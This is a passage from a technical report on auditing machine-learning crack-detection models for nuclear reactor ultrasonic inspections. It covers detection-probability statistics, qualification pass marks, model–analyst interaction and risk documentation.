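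Repeated tests can also inflate the count. Meyer and Holmes note that if ten teams each examine the same ten flaws, a study may list 100 observations. Repeating a test with human teams at least shows how much people differ, but running a frozen model ten times on one file adds no new information. Ten separate scans of a crack are more useful because they show how the model copes with variation in scanning, but they still test it on only one crack.

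Virtual flaws raise the same difficulty. In the exercise with the sharp breaks, the organisers made 66 virtual flaws, above the handbook's minimum of 60, from six real flaws in a test block and some small cracks in separate plates. Twelve teams examined the files, giving 792 observations. Their POD was much higher than in PARENT, and Meyer and Holmes do not consider it realistic. They suggest that the original recordings were too good, because the people who made them knew where the flaws were and could optimise the equipment. The large number of virtual flaws and observations could not correct for that.

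### The Swedish pass marks

SQC generally wants at least ten flaws in a trial, which Hjern describes as a reasonable statistical basis. A procedure must detect every flaw at or above the detection target to pass, so a pass with ten such flaws gives a lower limit on POD of 74 percent.

The pass mark for an individual analyst is lower. In a test with ten or more flaws, the analyst must find at least 80 percent of them. Finding eight out of ten gives a lower limit of 49 percent on the analyst's detection rate. An analyst with only an even chance of finding each flaw would find eight or more out of ten about one time in 18.

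This is less alarming because the analyst is not allowed to miss any flaw that reaches the acceptable crack depth, which is the depth the component can tolerate. If the detection target is 4 mm and the acceptable depth is 8 mm, both missed cracks must be between those depths. Such a crack is not yet dangerous, and the next inspection may find it before it becomes dangerous.

An analyst must find every flaw in a test with fewer than ten, but only eight in a test with ten. Someone with a POD of 90 percent would pass a nine-flaw test 39 percent of the time and a ten-flaw test 93 percent of the time, so a vendor who wants its analysts to pass has good reason to pay for the tenth flaw.

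The Ringhals model had to meet the pass mark for procedures, which is stricter. This mark suits a model better because every copy of a frozen model would miss the same cracks, whereas a plant may employ several analysts who miss different ones.

#### The limit on false calls

SQC also limits false calls to 20 percent of the number of relevant flaws, so a trial with ten flaws allows two. For smaller trials of analysts, Hjern's table allows no false calls with five or six flaws, one with seven or eight, and two with nine.

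This prevents a candidate from passing by reporting everything, but it is much less useful for predicting the workload at a plant, because it depends on the number of flaws rather than the amount of sound metal. Suppose the ten flaws are each 20 mm long. At SQC's usual ratio, the mock-ups would contain 400 mm of sound metal, so two false calls would amount to five per metre. Over the four miles in a reactor head, that rate would produce more than 30,000 false calls.

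The trial couldn't rule out such a model, although no plant would accept one and a vendor would be unlikely to offer one. For a screening model, the auditor should add long recordings of metal without flaws, which cost far less than mock-ups with cracks, and report false calls per metre.

### Can hard flaws and physics fill the gap?

Supporters of the European method intend ten flaws to be only part of the proof. They expect success with worst-case flaws to imply success with easier ones, and they rely on the technical justification for the rest. ENIQ itself has pointed out that proving a POD of 95 percent with 95 percent confidence would take 59 flaws of each type, all of them found. It argues that trials alone can't normally make a convincing case.

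This defence is sensible, but it leaves open how much the reasoning is worth. Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, proposed quantifying this by treating the technical justification as if it were a set of extra test flaws. Experts judge how many test flaws the justification is equivalent to and how strongly it supports detection.

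The calculation starts by treating every POD from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each hit then makes higher values more plausible, and each miss lower ones. The result is a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends only on the number of hits and misses. After n hits and no misses, the lower 95 percent limit is 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). The starting assumption has the same effect as one extra hit, so Gandossi and Simola need 28, 45 and 298 flaws instead of the 29, 46 and 299 required by the ordinary calculation.

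In one example, an inspection finds ten flaws out of ten. The experts decide that the justification is worth 20 trials, and they score it at 97.5 percent rather than 100 because one part of it suggests that the inspection could occasionally miss an awkward flaw. The justification therefore counts as 19.5 hits and half a miss. Together with the ten real hits, this gives a POD of just over 90 percent with 90 percent confidence, compared with 81 percent without the justification. Two-thirds of the evidence for the higher figure is expert judgement.

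In another example, the vendor's justification raises the number of test flaws needed instead of lowering it. The target is a POD of 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, which would take 28 flaws without any justification. The experts value the justification at 30 trials and score it at 91.5 percent, so it counts as about 27.5 hits and 2.5 misses. The inspection then has to find 45 real flaws out of 45.

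Gandossi and Simola call this an apparent paradox and attribute it to how the scores are interpreted. Taken literally, a score of 91.5 percent means the experts expect the inspection to miss about one flaw in twelve. That is barely better than the target, so they should need a lot of evidence to be confident. But experts may use 90 percent as a general mark for good work, with no particular miss rate in mind.

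Their alternative is to count the justification only as hits. In an example with a target of 95 percent at 95 percent confidence, a justification worth 27 hits reduces the number of real flaws needed from 58 to 31. This avoids the paradox but is generous to vendors, because even a weak justification can only help them.

A Swedish trial had ten flaws, and all were found. By the same method, the justification must be worth another 18 flaws, all found, to reach a POD of 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. It must be worth another 48 for a POD of 95 percent and 288 for 99 percent, at which point the ten real cracks are little more than a check on the reasoning.

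#### Credit for difficult flaws

Gandossi and Simola also calculate how much evidence difficult test flaws provide. They divide flaws into a hard class and an easier class, and assume only that the inspection is at least as good at finding the easier ones. Finding 10 out of 10 hard flaws then gives about the same confidence about the easier class as finding 20 out of 20 average flaws. That would raise the lower limit to roughly 87 percent, closing much of the gap.

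The auditor has to be careful about claiming both this credit and the credit for the justification, because the vendor often uses the justification to decide which flaws are hard. Gandossi and Simola warn that a mistake in the justification could lead to the wrong test flaws, and their method would then count the mistake twice. The model would pass an easy trial, and the faulty reasoning would also add to the score.

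### Does the reasoning apply to a learned model?

Physical reasoning can show that a crack will leave an echo in the recording, but not that a network will give the echo a high score. When inspectors follow a written procedure, it is a small step from predicting the echo to predicting that they will report it. If the procedure tells them to report every echo above a certain strength, and physics predicts a stronger one, they should report it.

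The auditor can treat detection as two steps, the crack leaving a usable echo and the model recognising it, and multiply their probabilities. Suppose physics gives good grounds for believing that 99 percent of cracks leave a usable echo, and the model has recognised ten such echoes out of ten. The lower limit for the second step is 74 percent, so the auditor can claim only about 73 percent for the whole inspection. Better physics could add at most one percentage point, so raising the figure further would require testing the model on more cracks.

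The credit for difficult flaws is also doubtful, because it assumes that whatever finds the hard flaws will find the easy ones. A model trained on hundreds of steeply tilted cracks, but hardly any upright cracks beside weld repairs, might find all ten tilted cracks in the trial and then miss an easier, upright crack beside a repair.

ENIQ suggests that flaw types that are rare in the training data can count as worst cases, which helps here. But if the auditor splits ten test flaws into five that are physically hard to detect and five that are rare in the training data, finding all ten supports a detection rate of only 55 percent for each kind. Proving 90 percent for each would take 29 flaws of each kind, with the model finding all of them.

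Larger flaws are not always easier to find, as Gandossi and Simola point out for conventional ultrasonics. Some techniques rely on faint waves from the tip of a crack, and a larger crack inside the metal may be harder to detect if its tip is close to the surface. A model may also miss a large crack because it looks unlike anything in the training data. A trial should therefore include some flaws well above the detection target, even though they seem too easy to be worth the expense.

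Gandossi and Simola reproduce a 1998 ENIQ table that gives the technical justification a large weight when a vendor upgrades software. Their own illustrative figures put that weight at 80 to 100 percent of the evidence, which could mean no trial at all. That would be a mistake for a retrained network, though it may be fine for a program that displays echoes in a clearer colour.

Once the auditor has recordings of 29 cracks, they can easily run the model on them and on thousands of versions with altered gain or noise. These tests can replace some of the physical reasoning about tolerances, but the sample still contains only 29 cracks.

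### A commercial model on about 40 flaws

We can apply this to the Pacific Northwest test of a commercial model, which Elen and colleagues identify as Box. Its maker, Trueflaw, also developed the Ringhals model with EPRI. They tested a version for pipe welds between different metals, so their figures don't apply to reactor heads.

Most of the mock-ups were pipe-to-nozzle joints 12 to 14 inches in diameter, and most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks running around the pipe. The team recorded its data with the procedure the developer had used for the training data, which should have suited the model. An experienced inspector then compared each mark with the known flaws.

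The team's slides don't give the underlying counts, but they can be inferred. A detection rate of 92.5 percent with three misses presumably means the model found 37 of 40 flaws. Its precision, the share of its reports that pointed to a real flaw, was 0.44, which implies about 84 reports. The slides also give an accuracy of 0.42, apparently the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false calls. Together, the precision and accuracy suggest about 48 false calls, though 47 would fit nearly as well after rounding.

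Elen and colleagues put the 95 percent bounds on the detection rate at 81.5 and 99.2 percent. The POD could therefore be well above 90 percent, but the test doesn't prove that it is at least 90 percent. With three misses, proving that would take 76 flaws. The number of independent flaws is also uncertain because the team scanned the welds from both sides. If it counted each side separately, 40 results could come from as few as 20 flaws.

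Under the Swedish rules for a procedure, this version would have failed on detection if any of the three missed flaws was at or above the detection target. It would certainly have failed on false calls, because the rules allow eight for 40 flaws and it made about six times as many. This comparison is a little harsh because the Swedish limit applies to reported flaws, and an analyst using Box would dismiss some of its marks before reporting anything.

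The figures also make the model look better than it is. The model often marked the same flaw several times, and the team discarded the repeats instead of counting them as false calls. In one example file, the model made six marks for two flaws. The team counted two detections and discarded three repeats and a mark of zero size, but an analyst would have had to look at all six marks.

Precision also depends on how many flaws the test pieces contain. On a sound weld every report is a false call, so the precision is zero however good the model is. To predict the workload at a plant, the auditor needs the rate of false calls on sound metal. The slides give a "false call probability" of 44 percent but not the denominator used to calculate it.

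The false-call rate can change several-fold depending on the length of the units used to calculate it. In PARENT, the organisers divided the sound metal into 25 mm units, and the teams made false calls in 21 of 844 units, or 2.5 percent. With 100 mm units, there would have been 211, and the same 21 false calls could have affected 10 percent of them. An auditor should ask for the number of false calls and the total length of sound metal, and calculate the false calls per metre.

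#### The newer version

The later version found every flaw in its test. If that test also used 40 different flaws, the lower limit on POD rises to 93 percent. That would be a good result, but the formula assumes a fresh test. If the developer had learned which three flaws the earlier version missed and adjusted the new one to find them, the perfect score would partly reflect that knowledge.

It is also unclear whether the new version is better at telling cracks from harmless echoes. It made more false calls too, so the developer might have achieved the same result by lowering the old version's threshold. To check, the auditor could set both versions to produce the same number of false calls on the same flaw-free metal, and then compare the flaws they miss.

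Elen lists POD curves among the laboratory's next steps, along with tests on digitally modified flaws and on models for reactor heads. The perfect score makes the curve harder to produce because fitting it requires misses. The laboratory will need to test the model on shallower flaws, including some it can't find.

In January 2026 Pacific Northwest presented further work on commercial systems, "Evaluation of Commercially Available Assisted Data Analysis for Inservice Inspections", at the annual meeting of the NRC and industry. An auditor considering Box should ask the laboratory for its latest counts of hits, misses and false calls, and for the size of every flaw the model missed.

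## How are the model and the human inspector judged together?

An analyst usually decides what to report, so testing the model alone doesn't show how many cracks a plant will find. The analyst may dismiss a correct mark as a weld echo, or notice a crack that the model missed. An auditor therefore has to judge the model and the analyst together, and the right test depends on how the plant divides the work between them.

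### Four ways to divide the work

ENIQ distinguishes four uses of a model.

| Use | What the analyst examines | What must be qualified, according to ENIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | All the data, before the model's results arrive | The model, since its results could influence the analyst |
| Alerts | All the data, with the model's marks showing | The model, since its marks influence the analyst |
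| Screening | Only what the model marks | Detection and location, plus flaw type and size if the model reports them |
| Full autonomy | Nothing | Detection, location, flaw type and size |

An analyst who receives alerts from the model is still responsible for the whole result, but with screening, as at Ringhals, the analyst is responsible only for what the model marks. One of the developers told EPRI Journal that AI "can do the easy job and leave the hard work for the inspectors". That easy job includes deciding, without a required check by analysts, that some 97 percent of the recording shows sound metal.

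Software that processes data before an analyst sees it can also replace part of the human work. ENIQ wants everything that such processing affects to be qualified. A noise filter, for example, might also remove the faint echo from a crack tip.

A plant can slip from one use to another without changing any software. Analysts who receive alerts are supposed to read all the data, but late in a night shift they may read only the parts the model marked, which means they are screening with a model that was approved for alerts.

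### Does a backup need qualification?

ENIQ concludes that a model needs qualification however a plant uses it, even as a second check when qualified people still do the whole analysis. It is concerned that analysts who see the model's results may be swayed by them, so the two analyses may not stay independent.

EPRI (2025) takes the opposite view, telling plants that after training they need no qualification to use its model for oversight, as a backup. This position is easiest to defend when the model is kept well separated from the required inspection. In a 2022 field trial, EPRI ran its model in parallel with the plant's qualified vendor. The two teams communicated only through the plant's own inspection staff, and the trial did not affect the vendor's schedule or results, so it is hard to see what qualifying the model would have protected.

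EPRI also sees no need for qualification when examiners use the model to review the previous outage's data just before they inspect the same component, but the model would then help form their expectations for the inspection. Sanquist and Harrison describe a similar bias at Palisades, where analysts relied on earlier reports that treated a growing crack as a harmless feature of the tube's shape. If a model had reviewed the old data and left that crack unmarked, it would have strengthened their mistake.

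EPRI also suggests that the model could support the independent second review that the industry requires, and might reduce the number of qualified examiners a plant needs. A plant that employs fewer examiners because it has the model is using it as more than a backup.

A model used as a backup can even make the result worse. If an analyst reports a faint crack, sees that an unqualified model gave it a low score, and withdraws the report, the model has helped remove a real flaw from the record. To prevent this, the analyst should sign and lock the report before seeing the model's results, and those results should only be able to add places to re-examine.

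With both rules in force, EPRI's position seems reasonable, and demanding a full qualification could discourage plants from adding a cheap extra check. Without them, ENIQ has the better argument. Even with both rules, the first reader may relax knowing that something will check the work. Bertovic (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, looked for this effect between human inspectors. Participants evaluated inspection data equally well alone and as the first of two inspectors. But they were mostly trainees, trainers and researchers, and the task took about an hour, so the result is weak evidence about weeks of shift work.

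### What two readers add up to

A hypothetical example shows why the division of work matters. Suppose there are 1,000 cracks, the model marks 95 percent of them, and an analyst recognises 95 percent of the cracks they look at.

In screening, the pair reports a crack only if both the model and the inspector detect it, so the chance of reporting it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Of 1,000 cracks, the pair reports about 900 and misses about 100, twice as many as either would miss alone.

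Screening could still be an improvement, because the analyst's 95 percent applies to a short list. If the same analyst would find only 85 percent of the cracks when reading everything for days, the model and analyst together do better. Czeszumska makes this argument for EPRI, presenting the model as a remedy for the fatigue, distraction and lack of independent review behind past misses. Reviewing a penetration takes about two minutes with the model instead of the usual 90. To judge the argument, the auditor needs to know how many cracks the plant's analysts find without the model.

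Now suppose that the model and the analyst both read everything, and a report from either one counts. They lose a crack only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, the chance of this is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and the pair finds 99.75 percent. (If a report counts only when both agree, the figure falls back to 90 percent.)

Misses are unlikely to be unrelated, because a faint echo is hard for anyone to detect. The general formula is:

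chance that both miss = chance that the model misses × chance that the analyst misses a crack the model missed

If the analyst misses half of the 50 cracks that the model misses, the pair misses 25 cracks instead of two or three. An auditor can estimate that fraction only from cracks the model has missed, so a trial that the model passes by finding every flaw can't be used to estimate it.

Alerts fall between these cases. Suppose the marks help the analyst, who now finds 98 percent of marked cracks and still finds 95 percent of unmarked ones. Together, the analyst and the model find about 979 of the 1,000. If the analyst grows careless about unmarked areas and finds only half of the cracks there, the total falls to 956. If the analyst finds less than 38 percent of the unmarked cracks, the analyst would do better without the model.

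### How marks affect the search

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) measured how misplaced marks affect the way airport security screeners search bags. They tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 X-ray images of bags, with up to 15 seconds for each. Simulated software drew a red frame around suspected explosives. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and made 32 false alarms.

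The researchers varied only where the false alarms appeared. One group saw them only on harmless bags, another only on bags that contained a gun or a knife somewhere else in the image, and a third saw an equal mix of both.

Screeners' miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher when some alarms drew attention to the wrong part of a bag. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to see. Screeners recognised many of the misplaced alarms as wrong, so they had not simply believed the software. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm. An ultrasonic analyst might likewise dismiss a marked weld echo and move on, missing a crack elsewhere in the same file. A model with many false calls, like the commercial one tested at Pacific Northwest, would create many opportunities for this mistake.

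The results for bombs were more encouraging. All three groups found at least 90 percent of them, although the software marked only 75 percent. Even if the screeners accepted every correct mark, they must have found at least 60 percent of the bombs the software left unmarked. But the researchers had told them how often the software was right and let them practise on 66 images with feedback. Analysts who have never seen their model miss a crack have less reason to look for cracks it hasn't marked.

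Bertovic found that people using an automated aid on inspection data accepted some of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers, mainly about flaw size. As a result, their final sizing was less reliable than the aid's own. Telling them that the aid was highly reliable did not change how they rated it. Bertovic attributes the accepted errors partly to a lack of checking, and thinks the participants may have overruled correct answers because they misunderstood the task. The sizing result gives an auditor a reason to test the analyst's final measurement as well as the model's.

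#### When flaws are rare

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In the airport experiment, 24 percent of the images contained a forbidden object. In real screening, the figure is about 2 to 4 percent, and is that high only because airports insert fake threats into the images and run covert tests. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alarms to do more harm at the lower rate, though they did not test this.

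The gap is far wider in reactor inspection. Flaws usually make up about a third of the length of SQC's blind mock-ups, compared with roughly one part in a million on a reactor head.

Screening leaves the analyst less data to review, but most of what the model marks is harmless. In the 2022 field trial, EPRI found that its model marked about 2 percent of the data. Weld features or mechanical effects caused about 56 percent of the marks, and noise caused 13 percent. On data from the American qualification programme, where flaws are plentiful, the model marked between 13 and 59 percent. An analyst could therefore learn from the qualification data that a mark often means a crack, and then spend an entire outage dismissing marks.

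### How much do inspectors vary?

The result for a pair also depends on the analyst. In *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017) gave nine trainees on an advanced inspection course the same kind of task, marking cracks in 150 ultrasonic images of a pipe weld. Most did better than a simple rule that reported any echo stronger than the noise, but their number of false calls varied widely. One trainee made 1,290, and the team had to exclude those results. Trainees who made more false calls did not clearly find smaller cracks, so differences in caution alone do not explain the variation.

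Four trainees then practised with a version that showed their hits and misses after each image. Three improved markedly, while the fourth got better at finding small cracks but still missed some large ones. The study was small and used only three physical cracks, but it suggests that an auditor should check whether analysts practised before the trial with feedback they will not get at the plant.

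*How NDT Companies Can Benefit From Human Factors Knowledge* (McGrath, Holstein and Bertovic, 2016) reports that even inspectors qualified to the same national standard performed differently in trials, especially on harder inspections. Job-specific training and better procedures more than doubled detection in some cases. In another programme, inspectors' detection rates varied from day to day and even between morning and afternoon. Much of this variation came from uneven hand scanning, which a machine-driven probe should largely avoid.

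Human readings of recorded images also vary. Sanquist and Harrison cite research from 1959 in which experienced radiologists missed 30 percent of the chest X-rays that showed disease. When they read the same cases again, they disagreed with themselves 20 percent of the time. In more recent work, the error rate is about 3.5 to 4 percent of all imaging studies, but that total includes images with nothing to find, so the miss rate among patients with disease could be much higher.

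#### The missed cracks at North Anna

In February 2012 a qualified inspection of a steam generator weld at the North Anna plant in Virginia missed five cracks. Workers machining the weld afterwards exposed two that went all the way through and were leaking. McGrath and colleagues report that the other three reached 50 to 70 percent of the way through, and that the root-cause analysis attributed the missed cracks to inadequate training and oversight.

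The equipment may have been at least as much to blame. In *Evaluation of Manual Ultrasonic Examinations Applied to Detect Flaws*, Anderson, Diaz and Doctor (2012) calculated that only about a quarter of the beam's peak strength reached the inner surface, where the cracks had to be found. When they also tried the plant's probes on its mock-ups, the echoes from the relevant cracks were at best about twice as strong as the noise, and stray echoes nearby made them hard to pick out even for people who knew where the cracks were.

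The weld had an unusual taper that the industry's blind mock-ups did not include, so the plant had relied on an open demonstration. Anderson and colleagues expected that few candidates would have passed a blind demonstration. They could not determine exactly why the inspectors missed the cracks, because the inspectors had scanned by hand and left essentially no data to review. The machining may also have made the cracks easier to detect afterwards.

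North Anna is therefore weak evidence about human error. Shearon Harris and Palisades are better evidence, because the cracks there were visible in the recordings. The NRC now thinks that time pressure, poor communication and errors in data analysis often contribute more to missed flaws than technology does. A model that reads recordings might help with errors in analysis, but it could not have found a crack at North Anna if the probe received no usable echo.

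### Testing the pair at work

The trial should use several ordinary analysts, not just the vendor's best. Each should read one set of recordings with the model and an equally difficult set without it, and half the analysts should start with the model. The auditor can then see whether the model helps, and should check this for each analyst because an average could hide one who accepts whatever the model suggests.

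The auditor should also plant some model errors, and can do so without altering the frozen model by editing its marks before the analysts see them. Deleting the mark from a real crack tests whether analysts still examine unmarked areas. Adding a mark to a harmless echo, in a file with an unmarked crack elsewhere, tests whether they stop searching too soon. If the procedure requires analysts to read only the marked areas, a crack outside them counts against the model alone.

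Too many planted errors in the model's results would put analysts on their guard and spoil the test. In another of Bertovic's experiments, participants checked the results of a supposed colleague, which contained 13 errors instead of the planned nine. The participants noticed that the colleague was unreliable and compensated, finding more flaws and making fewer false calls. One or two errors late in a session, after a long run of correct marks, would be more realistic, but the auditor would then need many analysts to collect enough results.

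Using realistic flaw rates also takes a lot of reading time. If one file in a hundred contains a flaw, a trial with 29 flaws needs 2,900 files. Reading them would take 4,350 hours at 90 minutes each, or about 193 hours at four minutes each, the average per penetration in EPRI's field trial. Ten analysts could share the 193 hours. It would take less time to test analysts at two flaw rates, say 20 percent and 2 percent, and measure how far detection falls at the lower one. Trials could insert virtual flaws into ordinary recordings, much as airports test screeners with fake threats, provided the flaws are realistic enough.

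The evidence on time pressure is mixed. McGrath and colleagues describe two studies that found no general decline in performance under pressure. In one, inspectors coped by concentrating on the most important information. In the other, quality suffered only when inspectors felt hurried. The auditor should therefore use the plant's real deadlines and shift lengths in the trial, and ask analysts how rushed they felt. A trial is unlikely to reproduce the conditions at Shearon Harris, where the two analysts had worked 24 and 17 days without a day off, so the certificate could limit working hours instead.

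People may also work more slowly because they are being tested. Bertovic describes experienced inspectors who spent hours on an area they would normally have finished much sooner, because they feared what their superiors would think. They returned to their usual pace once researchers assured them the results were anonymous. An auditor can record the time spent on each file and compare it with the plant's records. If analysts took much longer in the trial, the auditor should repeat the trial at the plant's pace before relying on the detection rate.

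## How is the risk written down and argued?

A trial measures how often a model and its analysts miss a crack. To judge whether that rate is safe enough, the auditor also needs to know what a missed crack could cause. In Sweden the licensee starts with a damage tolerance analysis, which estimates how long a crack would take to reach the largest size the component can safely tolerate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component can tolerate a crack 10 mm deep, that a crack can grow by up to 3 mm between inspections, and that the sizing error could be 2 mm. Subtracting the growth leaves 7 mm, which the Swedish nuclear power companies call the qualification defect. Subtracting the sizing error as well leaves a detection target of 5 mm.

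The 2 mm allowance matters most once the inspectors have found a crack. If they report a crack 6 mm deep and the plant doesn't repair it, the plant has to assume that it is 8 mm deep. That leaves room for only 2 mm of growth, so if the crack grows steadily, the next inspection is due after two-thirds of the normal interval. With a sizing error of 1 mm, the plant could assume 7 mm and keep the full interval. A sizing error larger than the allowance can be as dangerous as missing the crack. If a crack is 9 mm deep and the model measures it as 6 mm, the plant will still wait two-thirds of the normal interval, and the crack will reach 11 mm.

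A single miss near the detection target is less serious than missing an 8 mm crack, because only the smaller crack gives inspectors a second chance to find it. A 5 mm crack that everyone misses today will be at most 8 mm deep at the next inspection and 11 mm at the one after.

### From a miss rate to a risk

The risk from missed cracks in one inspection interval is roughly:

chance that a crack is present × chance that the inspection misses it × chance that it causes a failure before the next inspection

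All three depend on the crack's depth, so it is best to do the calculation separately for each range of depths and add the results. The figures below are again invented and cover one reactor head over one interval.

| Crack depth | Chance that one is present | Chance of a miss | Chance of failure before the next inspection | Risk per million intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 mm | 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
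| 7 to 10 mm | 1 in 500 | 5% | 2% | 2 |
| Over 10 mm | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 30% | 7.5 |

The total is 10.5 failures per million intervals, or about one in 95,000. Cracks deeper than 10 mm are 4 percent of the cracks but account for 71 percent of the risk. If the inspection missed 12 percent of them instead of 5 percent, which is about the miss rate for deep cracks in the PARENT trial, the total risk would double. Most of the risk may come from flaws much deeper than the detection target, although vendors and auditors concentrate on flaws near the target because those determine whether the system passes.

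The auditor should do the calculation once with the best estimates and once with the limits the trial supports. Suppose the trial included ten cracks deeper than 10 mm and the model found them all. The true miss rate for such cracks could still be as high as 26 percent. Using that figure in the bottom row raises the total fourfold, to about 42 per million.

The first column, how common cracks are, is uncertain too, because engineers estimate it from the cracks that inspectors have found. If past inspections found only half of them, the true frequency is twice the recorded one. A type of crack that a model always misses would never enter the plant's records, and the plant would look safer the longer it used the model.

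The total also has to be compared with a limit. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests several sources for that limit, including existing safety standards, the judgement of people who know the setting, and the performance of the system that the model would replace. For a reactor head, the existing system is a team of analysts who read all the inspection data. Comparing the model with that team would be fairest, but few plants know how many cracks their analysts miss.

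### Why repeated misses don't multiply

Several inspections may not catch what one inspection misses. In the example, a 5 mm crack has a 10 percent chance of being missed at the first inspection. By the second it is 8 mm deep and has a 5 percent chance of being missed. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent, or one crack in 200.

That calculation is valid only if the two misses are unrelated. A frozen model may have missed the crack because the crack is tilted or lies beside a weld repair, and neither condition will have changed by the next inspection. If the model misses half of such cracks a second time, it misses 10 percent × 50 percent, or one crack in 20, at both inspections, which is ten times the calculated rate. ENIQ counts the high repeatability of machine-learning systems as an advantage over human inspectors. It is an advantage in a trial, but across several inspections it also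 makes a model likely to repeat its mistakes.

People also repeat mistakes. At Palisades, analysts misread the same kind of signal at seven inspections in a row. But a plant can get an independent check from an analyst who trained elsewhere, which it can't get from a second copy of the model.

The auditor can roughly estimate how often misses repeat by having technicians prepare the surface again, remount the probe, and rescan the missed test flaws. When inspectors find a crack in the plant, the licensee can also run the model on recordings of the same spot from earlier outages to see when it would first have marked the crack. There will seldom be enough such cases for a reliable figure. Until there are, the cautious choice is to assume that the model will miss any crack it has missed once, and to claim no credit for the second inspection unless something about it is different.

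Using one model at many plants creates a similar problem. Imagine that 20 plants each have a crack of the same unusual type. If each plant has a separate team of analysts, and each team has a 10 percent chance of missing the crack, about two teams will miss it. Now suppose all 20 plants use one model, and there is a 10 percent chance that it can't recognise this type at all. There is then a 10 percent chance that all 20 cracks will be missed, and otherwise none will be.

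The average number of misses is two in both cases, so a risk calculation for a single plant won't show the difference. A regulator has to consider it, because 20 reactors with undetected cracks are much harder to deal with than two. Clean results from 19 plants also give the operator of the twentieth no reassurance. The one benefit is that a crack discovered at any plant can reveal the weakness at all of them, provided the others have kept their recordings and somebody tells their operators.

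A plant can reduce shared misses by adding a check that works differently, such as a simple rule that marks every echo above a certain strength, regardless of the model's score. The rule would catch few faint cracks, but it could catch a large, obvious one that the model missed because its training data contained nothing similar.

### The documents an auditor should expect

The main document in a European qualification is the technical justification. According to ENIQ's *Strategy and Recommended Contents for Technical Justifications* (2010), it should examine a specific proposition, for example that a procedure reliably finds fatigue cracks above a stated height and length, oriented within 5 degrees of a stated direction, in pipes of a stated material, diameter and thickness. The auditor can't test the proposition unless the vendor writes it that precisely.

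The table combines ENIQ's recommended sections with what its later guidance on machine learning adds to them.

| Section | What the vendor sets out | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input information | The component, the flaws to find and the objectives | Nothing specific |
| Overview of the system | Technique, procedure, equipment and staff | The model's role, its algorithm and the reason for using it |
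| Influential parameters | Everything that could change the result, with permitted ranges | The algorithm's possible failure modes, the datasets and the software version |
| Physical reasoning | Why the technique should reveal the flaws, and which are hardest | Mainly support for simulated or altered training data |
| Modelling | Calculated predictions of the signals | Nothing specific |
| Experimental evidence | Results from test pieces, earlier qualifications and plants | Most of the case, including error rates, their uncertainty and evidence against overfitting |
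| Parametric studies | The effect of varying one parameter at a time | Evidence that simulated data is representative |
| Equipment, analysis and staff | Why the hardware, analysis rules and training are adequate | Commissioning and version control |
| Review of the evidence | The performance achieved, and anything left unproved | The model's demonstrated capability |
| Advice on test pieces | What the practical trials should contain | Flaw types that are rare in the training data |
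| Conclusions | A statement of capability and any significant weaknesses | Improvements needed if the model falls short |

As part of the experimental evidence, ENIQ asks the vendor to estimate how much the results depend on the particular training data, for instance by training several models on different portions of it. Suppose five such models find 29, 29, 28, 29 and 19 of the same 29 cracks. The vendor will submit one of the good ones, but the fifth result shows that the method is sensitive to its training data, and the next retrained version might perform as badly.

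ENIQ advises vendors to submit a technical justification even if it has gaps, and to acknowledge the gaps. The qualification body can then order extra trials, decide that the gaps are unimportant, or issue a certificate with a caveat. ENIQ considers caveats undesirable but usually better than abandoning the qualification. A caveat protects the plant only if the people who use the model see it, so it belongs in the inspection procedure as well as on the certificate.

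#### The hazard analysis

The technical justification deals with whether the inspection finds flaws. It doesn't normally cover what happens when the inspection fails, so the auditor also needs a hazard analysis.

Hawkins and colleagues expect this analysis to identify concrete ways the model's output could contribute to harm. In the main sequence for a screening model, the model leaves a crack unmarked, the analyst never opens that part of the recording, the report lists no crack, the plant restarts, and the crack grows until the tube leaks. At Palisades, nobody stopped this sequence until a tube was leaking. For each step, the analysis should name whatever could stop the sequence, such as a second reader or a search for leaks, and estimate whether it would work in time.

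Other failures are less obvious. The software might stop halfway through a file and display the unread half as clean, attach a mark to the wrong tube, or understate a crack's depth. It might also produce so many marks that analysts start to dismiss them unread. A blind trial that counts hits and misses could easily miss the half-read files, because the software may crash only on the very long files that plants produce. A simple remedy is for the software to report how much of each file it has processed.

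#### The rest of the file

The auditor should ask for these documents as well:

- A data record, listing the specimen, flaw, equipment and labeller behind each recording.
- A test report with the raw hits, misses and false calls from every attempt, including failed ones.
- The limits of use, written so that an analyst can tell whether a recording falls inside them.
- A list of known failures. For each one the vendor should keep the recording, suggest a cause and state what it changed.
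- A statement of the residual risks, signed by whoever accepted them.

It helps to check the safety documents against each other. If the test report records three missed flaws but the list of known failures is empty, the vendor has left something out. If all three flaws were beside weld repairs, the limits of use should exclude weld repairs, or the statement of residual risks should explain why the plant accepts the danger.

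The licensee should sign that last document, because a vendor can describe the remaining risk but has no authority to accept it on the plant's behalf. More generally, *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), states that a plant may delegate some governance to its suppliers but remains legally accountable. ONR also warns that suppliers may cite intellectual property when a plant asks for evidence. The plant should settle this before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

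A useful statement of residual risk would give the miss rate that the trial could not rule out, the sizes and types of crack concerned, and the reason for accepting the risk. "The model may miss some flaws" is too vague. British law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so a British licensee would also have to compare the model with the alternatives. ONR wants that comparison to cover the whole life of the system, and notes that there is often little real-world data to support it.

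### A small safety case

A safety case sets out the argument that an inspection is safe. It starts with a claim about safety and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check. Without this argument, an auditor can have many good documents and still be unsure why, together, they show that the inspection is safe.

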